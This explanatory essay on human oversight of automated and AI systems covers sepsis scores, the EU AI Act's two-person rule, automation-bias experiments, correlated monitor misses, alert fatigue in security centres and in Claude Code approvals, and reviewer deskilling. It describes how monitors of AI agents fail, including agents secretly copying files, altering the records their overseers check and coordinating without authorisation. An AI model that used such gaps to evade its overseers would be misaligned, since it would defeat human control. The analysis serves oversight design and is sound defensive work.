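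His doubt is reasonable, because Drew and colleagues often saw faulty breathing traces in patients who were breathing adequately. Helen, the nurse, therefore checks the woman's breathing without relying on either machine. She watches her chest and counts 15 breaths in half a minute.

"I am concerned about bed four," she says. "I counted thirty breaths a minute, so the monitor is about right. What is the score based on?"

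Dr Weiss answers, correctly, that patients with low scores rarely have sepsis, but this is a weak argument because few patients have sepsis anyway. In Michigan, 98 per cent of the patients whom the AI system did not flag were free of sepsis, compared with 96 per cent of all patients in the analysis. The absence of a flag therefore only halved the risk, from about 4 per cent to 2. A threshold that catches 60 per cent of sepsis cases also leaves 40 per cent unflagged.

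Helen makes her second challenge. "I am uncomfortable leaving her. Her blood count isn't back, and we aren't supposed to rely on the score in the first hour without one. Will you examine her now?"

The restriction she mentions is real. Epic advises hospitals to ignore the second version's scores in the first hour if there is no blood count, and in Michigan 30 per cent of sepsis cases met those conditions. Dr Weiss could answer adequately by examining the woman or by finding a blood count that Helen has overlooked, but not by repeating the score.

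If he still refuses, Helen says, "This is a safety issue. I'm calling the senior doctor," and makes the call. This works only if the hospital has given nurses the right to call and a senior doctor picks up. If nobody answers, the department's safe default could be to treat the woman as a possible sepsis case until a doctor has examined her. Helen is right to insist even if the woman turns out to have an ordinary fever, because nobody could have known that from the score.

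### From patients to AI agents

An AI oversight team can fairly easily take the same measurements as these studies. For each type of alert, it can record how many were correct and how many required action, so that reviewers don't judge a rare and serious alert by the average for all alerts. It can also track how long the slowest tenth of responses took, because the median may be short even when some alerts wait for an hour.

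Finding out what the monitors miss is harder. A hospital usually learns within days whether a patient had sepsis, but a company may never learn that an agent secretly copied some files. The company could check a random sample of the actions that no monitor flagged. OpenAI, for example, sends 5 per cent of unflagged activity to an AI reviewer. But if only one in 1,000 unflagged actions is harmful, a random sample of 1,000 would miss them all about 37 per cent of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). Planting known faults would give a quicker estimate, at least for the kinds of fault the team can think of.

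Helen's best evidence came from counting breaths herself. In the server room, Ines can't observe an agent that directly, and the agent may be able to alter some of the records she depends on. Her team should know before a shift begins which source to check when a monitor's all-clear looks wrong, and Ines should have permission to open it without asking Farid or Tom.

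## The two-person rule in EU law, tested against experiments on pairs and groups

When an AI system identifies someone at a distance, for example by comparing faces on a station camera with a list of wanted people, European Union law will require at least two people to confirm the match before anyone acts on it. The rule is based on the assumption that two people catch mistakes that one would miss. When researchers tested this on students working with faulty automation, pairs did no better than individuals.

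### What an overseer must be able to do

The EU AI Act came into force in August 2024. It sets detailed duties for high-risk systems, which include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, and AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. Under the Act, a system's provider is the company that develops it, and its deployer is the organisation that uses it.

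Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The text on the European Commission's page *Article 14* lists five things that overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
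- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state.

The five abilities on this list cover, in some form, most of the four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for an effective overseer. They include knowledge and the power to intervene, and awareness of automation bias should help an overseer stay attentive. The list does not cover motivation, so an overseer who mainly wants to clear the queue could have all five abilities and still approve everything.

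### The second person and the exceptions

The two-person rule is in the last paragraph of Article 14 and applies only to remote biometric identification. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The rule does not cover systems that only confirm that people are who they claim to be, such as passport gates.

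The requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Police and border guards have obvious uses for such systems, so only one person may review some of the most consequential matches.

Article 26 also prohibits police who search recorded material with such a system from relying on its output alone to make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on a person. The article does not specify how much a reviewer must contribute before a decision no longer rests on the output alone.

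Under a recital in the Act's introduction, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, the two people may come from one or more organisations, and one of them may be the person operating the system. The operator who ran the search can therefore be the first verifier, even if that person already believes the match is correct. Under the same recital, the rule should not create an unnecessary burden.

An agent that maintains ordinary company servers, like the one Ines, Tom and Farid oversee, would probably not be high-risk under the Act, and the two-person rule would certainly not apply to it. An organisation could still adopt a similar rule voluntarily.

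### What deployers must do, and from when

Deployers must assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", according to the European Commission's page *Article 26*. They must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. After a serious incident, they must immediately inform the provider first, then the distributor and the authorities.

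The duty to suspend is a legal escalation trigger, but it is much vaguer than OpenAI's example of a trigger, unauthorised coordination between agents. Two reviewers on a night shift may disagree about what counts as a reason to suspect a risk. The deployer therefore has to decide in advance which signs justify suspending the system and who on the shift may do it.

Deployers remain free to organise their own staff and resources. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* reports that teams often point to an organisation chart as proof of human oversight and assume it is enough. A chart can show who was responsible, but not whether they had time to look at the cases.

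The high-risk obligations were due to apply from 2 August 2026. On 24 July, the EU published an amendment, which Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* says entered into force on 27 July. Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products. Annex III includes remote biometric identification, so the two-person rule will apply from December 2027. The European Commission's current text of Article 14 shows no changes to the wording.

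### What the law leaves to the organisation

Langer and colleagues note that the Act contains few specifications for the technical design of oversight, and the legal working group at their seminar saw a need for technical standards. Spain's AI agency, AESIA, has issued a *Human oversight guideline* that covers Article 14 paragraph by paragraph and has a part on biometric identification.

The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) does not interpret the law, but it challenges several assumptions about how human oversight works in practice. One is that people with the authority to override a system will feel free to do so. They may hold back for fear of the consequences if the system turns out to have been right.

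Expertise does not remove the problem either. The EDPS cites an experiment in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell significantly among radiologists at every level of experience. The EDPS advises deployers to treat a system as though it were making decisions on its own if reviewers rely heavily on its recommendations.

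Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 prescribes how the two verifiers should communicate. The word "separately" in Article 14 suggests that each must examine the match, but the article does not specify whether the second person may know the first one's verdict or whether the two may discuss the match beforehand.

If the two disagree, the deployer cannot act on the match, because at least two people must confirm it. But the paragraph does not expressly prevent the deployer from asking a third and then a fourth colleague until two say yes. If four people each had an independent 10 per cent chance of accepting a false match, at least two would accept it about 5 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent if only two people were asked. A deployer should therefore decide beforehand who settles a disagreement and what new evidence that person needs.

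The two articles also set no limit on the number of cases. If a proper comparison of two faces takes two minutes, a reviewer working an eight-hour shift without a break can make 240. If the system produces 480 matches in that shift, the reviewer has one minute for each. Enough time could reasonably count as part of the "necessary support" in Article 26, but the article gives no figure.

### Skitka's pairs and individuals

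In the 1990s, the psychologist Linda Skitka and her NASA colleague Kathleen Mosier studied how people use automated aids that are usually right. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes a simulated flight on a computer. Participants kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. An automated aid signaled when an event required them to press a button. The researchers told participants that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right.

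In one experiment, 80 students responded to 100 events, some with an aid that announced events and gave instructions, and some without it. The aid failed to announce six of the events. Students with the aid watched less closely for these and missed an average of 2.44, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them even though the correct information was on the screen. Students with the aid still did better over all 100 events, with about 89 correct responses against 84.

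The next experiment tested whether a second person would help. Of the 144 students, 48 worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. In each pair, the "pilot" handled the joystick and pressed all the buttons. Both the pilot and the "co-pilot" were responsible for monitoring events, but the co-pilot did so while working through up to 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. There were again six unannounced events and six wrong instructions.

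On average, participants missed 1.85 of the unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the wrong instructions. Whether they worked alone or in a team made no significant difference to either figure. The journal version, Skitka and colleagues' *Automation bias and errors* (2000), concludes that teams and solo performers were equally likely to make each kind of error.

Comparing this result with what two independent watchers would miss shows how strong it is. An average of 1.85 misses out of six is a rate of 31 per cent. If two people had watched independently, and either could have raised the alarm, both would have missed an event about 9.5 per cent of the time (0.31²), or about 0.6 of the six events. For the wrong instructions, the same calculation gives about 1.8 misses instead of 3.25.

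The experiment was large enough to detect gains of that size. The standard error of the difference in missed events between 48 pairs and 48 individuals was about 0.37, so an improvement of more than one event would very probably have shown up, but an improvement of half an event could easily have gone undetected. The results are therefore evidence against the idea that a second person works like an independent detector, but they don't prove that a second person is useless.

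The pairs were students, the co-pilot was busy with arithmetic, and Skitka describes no rehearsed exchange for them to use. A pair that had practised challenge-and-response might have done better. But the arithmetic makes the experiment more realistic in one respect, because in many workplaces the second reviewer also has other duties. A parallel NASA study also found automation bias in two-person crews of pilots, though it had no solo pilots for comparison.

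### Training people about automation bias

The experiment also tested the kind of awareness that Article 14 requires. Some participants were told only that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and map, while others were told that they must. A third group was also told that they must, and learned about automation bias and the two kinds of error it causes.

The group that learned about the bias followed 2.59 wrong instructions on average, a third fewer than the 3.84 followed by the group that learned only that they could check. The group that was only ordered to check followed 3.31, which was not significantly fewer than 3.84. Half of all participants also saw the word "Verify" next to each instruction, but this made no measurable difference.

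None of the training reduced the number of missed events. This is plausible, because a wrong instruction gives people something to check, but nothing prompts them to look for an event that isn't announced. Teaching reviewers about automation bias may help them reject a false face match, but there is no evidence here that it helps them find a wanted person the system missed. A deployer also can't rely on an on-screen notice to make people check.

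### Diffusion of responsibility

When people share a responsibility, each person often feels less of it. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, and the resulting drop in effort social loafing. Skitka cites a 1989 experiment in which people spotting brief flashes on a screen made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone.

People can also feel that a machine has taken over part of their responsibility. In Skitka's first experiment, students who felt that the aid had relieved them of responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds. They reported this feeling afterwards, so some may have been explaining errors they already knew about.

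The presence of other people can also improve performance. Robert Zajonc proposed in 1965 that it strengthens whatever response comes most readily, which would explain why it helps with familiar tasks and can interfere with difficult ones. On this theory, a colleague's presence would help a reviewer who is used to looking closely, but could hinder one who has become used to approving every match.

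The first of two verifiers may approve a doubtful match because a second will check it, and the second may then defer to the first's approval. A deployer can discourage this by having each verifier record a verdict and the facial features they based it on. It can also occasionally add known false matches to the queue to see which verifiers accept them.

### Judging separately before talking

Suppose Tom says "It's a backup" before Ines has looked at the network log. She reads the log with that explanation in mind and may pay less attention to an unfamiliar address. If she agrees with Tom, Farid hears two people confirm a backup, although Ines might have reached a different conclusion alone.

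Ines and Tom could instead each take ten seconds to write down a verdict and the main evidence for it, then read their notes aloud. Ines might write "Theft, address unknown", and Tom "Backup, Monitor B's report". Farid would immediately know that they disagree and that only Ines has used the log.

The two reviewers still have to talk after reaching their separate verdicts. One may know that the address is new and the other that the company changed its backup provider yesterday, and neither fact is conclusive on its own. Separate verdicts keep both facts from getting lost before the discussion.

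The pilots' spoken checklist works differently, because the second pilot hears the item and answers with a reading from an instrument. This suits questions such as whether internet access is blocked. When reviewers have to interpret something, such as a blurred face or an agent's intentions, the first person to speak can influence the other much more.

### How much a second check is worth

If two monitors, human or artificial, each miss 10 per cent of faults and their errors are independent, only 1 per cent of faults get past both. But if the second misses 60 per cent of what the first misses, 6 per cent get past both. The second monitor then catches only 40 per cent of the first one's misses, instead of 90 per cent.

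The share that both monitors miss is the first monitor's miss rate multiplied by the share of those misses that the second also misses. The second monitor's overall accuracy is not enough to work this out.

Two reviewers can miss the same faults even if they never speak. Suppose that 100 out of 600 faults are hard to see, and that each reviewer has a 60 per cent chance of missing any hard one but always catches the other 500. Each reviewer misses 60 faults, or 10 per cent of the total. The second reviewer also misses 60 per cent of the 60 that the first missed, so neither catches 36 faults, or 6 per cent. Judging separately prevents the reviewers from influencing each other, but it does not make the hard faults easier to see. For that, one of them would need different evidence, such as the full video instead of a single blurred frame.

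Requiring two reviewers to confirm a face match also means that either of them can wrongly block a true one. Suppose a system proposes 1,000 matches, of which 100 are false, and each reviewer accepts 10 per cent of the false matches and rejects 5 per cent of the true ones.

| | One reviewer | Two reviewers, independent errors | Two reviewers, 60 per cent overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| False matches accepted (of 100) | 10 | 1 | 6 |
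| True matches rejected (of 900) | 45 | 88 | 63 |

In the last column, the second reviewer repeats 60 per cent of the first reviewer's errors of each kind. Whether avoiding false matches is worth losing some true ones depends on how the match will be used. Wrongly detaining someone is serious enough to justify the loss, but in a search for a missing child the deployer might prefer to follow up every match that either reviewer finds plausible.

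### Two related AI models

Because related AI monitors tend to miss the same faults, an organisation should choose a second monitor for how well it catches the faults the first one misses. Suppose Monitors A and B each miss 10 per cent of faults, and B misses 60 per cent of the faults that A misses. Monitor C misses 20 per cent of all faults but only 25 per cent of those that A misses. A and B together miss 6 per cent of faults, while A and C together miss 2.5 per cent, so C is the better second monitor even though it misses more faults than B overall.

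The team can estimate the overlap by planting faults and counting how many both monitors miss, but it needs to plant many faults. If it planted 200 and Monitor A missed 20, of which Monitor B also missed 12, the estimate would be 60 per cent. With only 20 misses, the true figure could plausibly be from about 39 to 78 per cent. Planted faults may also be easier to detect than real ones.

If people look only at alerts, adding more of them does not help with a fault that both monitors miss. When the aid was silent, neither training nor a second person made a measurable difference for Skitka's students, and Ines and Tom would be in the same position. One of them would have to check some unflagged activity as a regular task.

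### Groups with an AI adviser

Skitka's aid gave short instructions, while later experiments used AI models that make predictions about a case. *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang and colleagues, 2023) compared individuals and groups who had an AI model's advice when judging whether defendants would reoffend. Groups relied on the AI more than individuals, whether it was right or wrong. They were also more confident than individuals when they overruled a wrong recommendation, and by one measure their decisions were fairer.

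This finding suggests that discussion may not correct automation bias. If several members have seen the same recommendation, everyone may start from it, and each person who accepts it makes it look better supported. The participants were not professionals with a rehearsed protocol, though, so the finding may not apply to a trained oversight team.

In a 2024 follow-up, Chiang and colleagues had a large language model play devil's advocate for groups. It argued against the AI's recommendation in some groups and against the majority's opinion in others. Only some versions could respond to what the group said. The versions that opposed the AI's recommendation showed some promise in helping groups rely on the AI when it was right and not when it was wrong. The devil's advocate generally did not make the work feel much harder.

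If a model playing devil's advocate objects to every recommendation, its objections, unlike a colleague's real doubt, are no evidence that a particular recommendation is wrong. They are useful only if their arguments lead people to recheck the evidence. A team that hears 40 objections in a shift, most of them to correct recommendations, could also start ignoring them, as nurses do with false alarms. It would make sense to use a devil's advocate only before decisions that are hard to reverse. The two-challenge rule should apply to concerns a person actually holds, not to objections a model produces on request.

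### When a second opinion disagrees

In *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), Lu and colleagues reported three randomised experiments on how a second opinion affects people who already have an AI recommendation. They measured over-reliance (following the AI when it is wrong) and under-reliance (rejecting its advice when it is right).

When participants always saw the second opinion next to the AI's recommendation, over-reliance fell but under-reliance rose, whether the opinion came from another person or from a second AI model. Participants became more sceptical of the AI in general, but no better at telling when it was wrong.

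An invented example shows why a second opinion may bring no benefit. Suppose an AI is right in 80 out of 100 yes-or-no cases. A reviewer follows 76 of its 80 correct recommendations and rejects 6 of its 20 wrong ones, making 82 correct decisions. With a second opinion, the reviewer rejects 12 of the wrong recommendations but follows only 70 of the correct ones. The total is still 82, and the reviewer has had twice as much to read.

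In the third experiment, 336 online workers judged the sentiment of texts and could request a second opinion from another person. Across all participants, the pattern was similar. Among those who asked at least once, over-reliance fell without a rise in under-reliance, but only when the second opinions agreed with the AI relatively often. Lu and colleagues compared those who asked with similar participants who never saw a second opinion, but the two groups may still differ in ways that are hard to measure.

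One possible reason for this condition is that a second opinion that constantly contradicts the AI does little to help people spot the real errors, while a rarer disagreement stands out. An oversight team could test this on its own monitors by recording how often each one disagrees with the AI and how often it is right when it does.

Judging the sentiment of a text is also far simpler than deciding whether an agent is stealing data, and the online workers bore no responsibility for what happened next. The experiment still suggests a sensible order for Ines. She could read the log and note her own verdict, then read Monitor A's alert, and open Monitor B's explanation only if she is still unsure. If the monitors disagree, a third related model is unlikely to settle the matter, because it may share one monitor's error. Ines would do better to name the fact they differ on, such as who owns the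 destination address, and ask Tom to look it up.

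## A submarine proposal for sending fewer AI alerts to busy reviewers

Separate verdicts and second opinions take time. Suppose Ines, Tom and Farid each spend five minutes on an alert. Each clears 12 an hour, so the team clears 36. If 60 arrive every hour, the backlog grows by 24 an hour. After two hours, 48 alerts are waiting. If the team takes them in order of arrival, a new alert waits 80 minutes (48 ÷ 36 × 60). In the server room example, the last customer record would have left the building after four minutes.

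The backlog also outlasts the flood. If arrivals later fall to 30 an hour, the team can clear only six old alerts an hour and needs eight hours to catch up. If two people have to judge every alert separately, the team clears only 18 alerts an hour in total.

### Why faster clicking hides the problem

The team could eliminate the backlog by spending three minutes on each alert instead of five. Each reviewer would then clear 20 an hour, and the waiting time on a manager's dashboard would fall to almost zero.

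Suppose ten of the 120 alerts in those two hours concern real attacks, and a reviewer recognises 90 per cent of real attacks in five minutes but only 60 per cent in three. At three minutes per alert, the team closes all 120, recognises six attacks and dismisses the other four. At five minutes per alert, it gets through 72, recognises five or six attacks and leaves about four in the queue.

The teams recognise nearly the same number of attacks. But a manager who sees 48 alerts waiting can call in help, and someone may still find the four attacks among them. Nobody will look for the four that the fast team marked as harmless, because in the records those mistakes look just like correct decisions.

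### Alert queues in security operations centres

Security operations centres, which watch an organisation's network for intruders, have had this problem for years. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) analysed 115 million network alerts from a nine-person centre at an American supercomputing institute. The centre received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. If each alert took five minutes to read, nine people working eight hours could read 864, less than 4 per cent of the lower figure. Software therefore has to do most of the sorting, and since 2020 a router has handled some alerts automatically, for instance by blocking the address they came from.

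About one alert in 10,000 involved a successful attack. At least 27 per cent came from failed attempts, and 49 per cent were "benign triggers", which are correct detections with a legitimate explanation. For example, an alert about an outdated program is a benign trigger if the organisation knowingly keeps the program to support an old system. In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21. They too found that most so-called false positives were benign triggers.

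These alerts are already accurate, so a more accurate detector would not remove them. Someone has to tell the software what the organisation permits, and that step can also go wrong. The port sweep at OpenAI may have looked like a benign trigger.

Clearing the whole queue would not have caught every attack either. Four of the 11 successful attacks in the period left no network alerts from which the centre could have detected them. These figures cover one research network that is unusually open to outsiders, but they come from logs, whereas industry surveys rely on what staff say about their own work. In one such survey, cited by Fuchs (2026), two-thirds of centres said they could not keep pace with their alerts.

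False alarms also slow reviewers down. In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023), 51 volunteers each judged 50 alarms about people who had apparently logged in from two distant cities within an impossibly short time. In one group half the alarms were false, and in the other 86 per cent were. The second group took 40 per cent longer. If Ines, Tom and Farid slowed as much, they would clear about 26 alerts an hour instead of 36.

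The two groups did not differ significantly in the share of real alarms they recognised. But of the alarms a typical member escalated, 80 per cent were real in the first group and only 33 per cent in the second. Both groups judged about three-quarters of the alarms correctly, so most of this gap is due to the second group's lower base rate of real alarms. Participants decided faster as the session went on, but the experiment doesn't show whether they had learned the task or grown tired. No new alarms arrived while they worked, so the experiment did not test a flood.

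### How analysts use language models

Analysts seem to use language models mostly for smaller jobs than handling the alert queue, though the models might help with that too. In *LLMs in the SOC*, Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025) examined 3,090 questions that 45 analysts at a security company asked GPT-4 over ten months. The analysts mostly asked it to explain technical data, such as an unfamiliar command, or to improve their writing, and made the decisions themselves. Singh and colleagues advise that such tools present evidence rather than recommendations.

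The analysts were volunteers, and the model had no access to the company's systems, so it could hardly have judged a whole incident. The analysts' restraint may partly reflect what the tool could do in 2023 and early 2024. But in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), an interview study with 25 practitioners, a majority still rejected language models for core decisions such as detecting attacks, and over-reliance was a central concern.

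Having a model summarize what reviewers read also has risks. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes a study of 18 analysts and 50 real incidents. Summaries written by a model alone often left out critical details or introduced errors. Summaries that analysts and the model wrote together could save effort and were easier to read.

### The proposal, step by step

Most systems sort alerts by how risky an event looks and how confident the AI model is. They treat the reviewer as equally able to read the result at any moment. In *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, Conklin, Gao and North (2026) propose a system that also accounts for how busy the reviewer is.

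In the proposal's example, a fire control technician on a submarine tracks nearby vessels, helps plan the use of weapons, and also watches a security display for nearly a thousand devices. An alert about hidden malicious software may appear next to one about a printer update. Some alerts require repairs that the crew cannot make at sea, and others never go away, so the technician learns to ignore the display.

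An AI system investigates each suspicious event and writes a reasoning trace, a step-by-step justification of its verdict. The proposed software first estimates the risk of each trace from the model's confidence, signs that the stated reasoning may be unreliable, and features such as length. A long trace suggests a difficult case and takes longer to review.

The software then estimates the crew's load from data the submarine already records. Like the researchers at the simulated formaldehyde plant, Conklin and colleagues want to avoid sensors worn on the body. Under their draft rules, any of the following means high load:

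- a torpedo in the water or a person overboard;
- travel at the surface or at periscope depth;
- more than 15 vessels or other contacts to track;
- three or more manoeuvres in the past hour.

Sailing deep or running a training exercise counts as low load. The higher the load, the less review time the software assumes is available.

Finally, it chooses one of four actions for each trace:

- handle the event automatically and log it;
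- ask the technician to check the single riskiest step;
- ask for a review of the whole trace;
- send the case to a security team ashore, if the submarine can communicate.

The proposal allocates the available time to the most valuable reviews first. Suppose 40 traces arrive in an hour, a full review takes four minutes and checking one step takes one minute. With 50 minutes available, the technician could review ten traces in full, check one step in each of ten others and leave 20 to the software. With 12 minutes, the technician could do two full reviews and four single-step checks, leaving 34 traces to the software.

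Conklin and colleagues give no formula for this choice. A long trace counts as riskier but also takes longer to review, and they don't specify which should matter more. If review time mattered more, the hardest cases would be the first to drop out of human review.

### Why load and cyber exposure are separate

The software also estimates cyber exposure, which is how likely the submarine's current outside connections are to let in an attack. It raises the threshold for sending unimportant alerts to the technician when load is high and lowers it when exposure is high.

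| Situation | Load | Exposure | Effect on alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep, with no outside connection | Low | Low | The technician can review more traces personally |
| Routine radio contact | Low | High | More alerts reach the technician |
| Evading a torpedo with no outside connection | High | Low | The software holds back low-value alerts |
| Crowded passage with an open connection | High | High | Depends on the alert's importance and whether the crew can reach help ashore |

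A single score would lose this information. If the software subtracted exposure from load on a ten-point scale, a crowded passage with an open connection (9 − 9) would get the same score as a quiet hour in deep water (1 − 1), even though the two crews need very different treatment.

The connection to shore also determines whether the submarine can get help. Conklin and colleagues write that the conditions that raise the load also cut the crew off from shore, but their own rules only partly support this. Under those rules, a submarine is cut off when it is deep, but its load is then low. The load is high when it is shallow, where it can communicate unless it is keeping radio silence.

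The paper is also unclear about whether alert volume should count in estimating the crew's capacity. The draft rules exclude the number of alerts unrelated to cyber security, partly because an attacker might influence it, but elsewhere the paper lists alert volume as an input. If cyber alerts counted, an intruder could trigger hundreds of trivial ones to make the crew appear overloaded, which would raise the threshold for sending other alerts.

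The design is untested, and Conklin and colleagues call its central claim, that such data can predict how well a person reviews alerts, "a falsifiable hypothesis rather than a result". Their thresholds still need calibration against recorded data and people's actual performance. Researchers could do this by planting the same faults in calm and busy periods and comparing how many the technician catches. If the submarine's data predicted the difference no better than the AI model's confidence did, the added complexity would be unnecessary.

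### Does it hide alerts when people are busiest?

The most serious objection is that showing fewer alerts when the crew is busiest could hide one about an intrusion. The paper's own description of life on board implies that an intrusion at those times would do the most damage and be hardest to repair.

Conklin and colleagues reply that high load raises the threshold for sending an alert only if the alert is low-value, and that high exposure lowers the threshold regardless of load. They also require the software to keep every trace it handled automatically, so that people can audit the decision later. And they want a rule that reviewers must regularly check a sample of the cases the software would otherwise have handled alone, which should keep them in practice and stop them from trusting the software blindly.

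The software still has to recognise which alerts have low value. If it underestimates the risk of an attack, it is less likely to alert reviewers when they are busy. The exposure estimate does not solve this, because it measures current connections. Malicious software that came aboard in port could become active later, while the submarine is cut off and the exposure estimate is low.

The paper doesn't say who audits the logged traces or how soon. An audit after the watch would come too late to stop an attack during it.

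Forced review is better at measuring the software's mistakes than at stopping an attack in progress. Suppose the software handles 600 alerts during a watch, three of them real attacks, and a person reviews a random 5 per cent. The sample has only about a 14 per cent chance of including at least one of the attacks (1 − 0.95³). At five minutes each, the 30 reviews would take two and a half hours, and the paper does not specify whether they continue while the crew is evading a torpedo. Stopping them would leave the decisions made under the highest load unsampled, while continuing them would use up the time the software was meant to save.

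A lower threshold has a similar drawback, because it sends more alerts to someone who has no time for them when load and exposure are both high. The crew then needs another person or a safe default, and it can't switch off a submarine's combat system until the queue is shorter.

A company's oversight team could adapt the idea more easily, because it can usually call in colleagues. It could estimate load from the number of open incidents and people on shift, and exposure from whether an agent currently has internet access or can change live data. It would need a separate load estimate for each person, because a figure for the whole team could look moderate while Ines has 40 alerts in her queue and Tom has none.

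### How often people catch a dangerous request

Sending people fewer alerts may also reduce approval fatigue. In Claude Code, a programming tool, an AI agent can ask the user's permission before it runs a command. Users approve 97 per cent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This rate alone does not prove that users are careless, because most requests are probably harmless.

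Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Testers who clicked quickly also saw more requests, so the decline may partly reflect which testers got that far.

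An automatic check that Anthropic was about to make the default blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The company was testing its own product, and the testers might have been more careful if they had been working on their own projects. Another Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports that an earlier version of the check missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. In it, Anthropic warns against replacing careful human review with the check for high-stakes systems.

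The results also show how much a tired person adds to such a check. The automatic check missed 116 of the 1,053 commands, and testers caught six of those, or about 5 per cent. They caught 137 of the 937 commands that it blocked, or about 15 per cent. Testers therefore did worse on the commands that the software missed, where a second check was most needed, although six cases are too few for a precise estimate.

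Users reject 39 per cent of the whole plans Claude presents, compared with 3 per cent of its individual requests. They seem to look harder at larger decisions, though a plan also offers more to disagree with. The difference fits the view of a security chief interviewed in TechTarget's *The human in the loop is falling asleep*. He wants other agents to pick out what a person should inspect, and would reserve human approval mainly for irreversible actions.

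### Can routine approval erode skill?

A break may cure fatigue, but Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing AI agents also does slower damage, which they sum up as "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the "irony of automation". The more a system does by itself, the less its operators practise, yet they need the most skill when something unusual goes wrong and they must take over.

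AI agents may make this worse because developers often train models on people's reactions. Suppose Tom is tired and approves any plan with a fluent explanation. If a developer counts his approvals as successes, training may reward plans that are easy to skim, and Tom will have even less reason to look closely.

One counterargument is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise as they happen. The distinction is fair, but it does not show how quickly skill declines. Much of their evidence comes from people who used AI for tasks such as writing essays or code, and from users' own reports. The drop in Anthropic's study happened within a single session, so it is weak evidence of declining skill. Researchers would have to test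 the same reviewers over months, including on work without AI, to measure that decline.

Several of the proposed remedies are practical even if the damage turns out to be small:

- Reviewers regularly do the underlying task without AI.
- They rotate between tasks and take compulsory breaks.
- Nobody oversees an output whose approval benefits them.
- Managers plant known errors, and a missed one leads to a break, a change of task or retraining.

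Managers can also watch for review times that fall while the approval rate stays the same. This would reveal when reviewers are keeping the queue short by clicking through alerts quickly. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such tracking is workplace surveillance, that employers could use the data to judge staff, and that people may change their behavior to improve their measured results. A reviewer who knows that the software records review time can leave an alert open while doing something else.

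The submarine proposal may help preserve the technician's skill in calm periods, when the technician reviews more traces in full. During long busy periods, though, the technician would mostly see single highlighted steps and get little practice at finding the important step in a complete trace.

### Oversight as a job

Reviewing alerts can be a bad job even when they are well filtered. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* describes four workshops in which computer scientists and psychologists checked an AI system's grading of student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's typical mistakes, settle borderline cases or pick tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade.

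The participants wanted a clear role, insight into how the AI reached its decisions, a meaningful contribution and contact with other reviewers. The researchers combined these wishes with a psychological model in which good work has stimulating tasks, a chance to master them, autonomy, good relationships and tolerable demands. From this they drew up 12 considerations for designing the software that overseers use.

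The workshops recorded what people liked, but a method people like can still miss errors. A reviewer who picks the easy cases may have a better day and overlook the dangerous ones. But if Ines spends every shift approving single steps that software has chosen for her, she may stop caring whether the choices were right. Her team could give each member some time to investigate patterns in the AI's mistakes while a colleague watches the queue.
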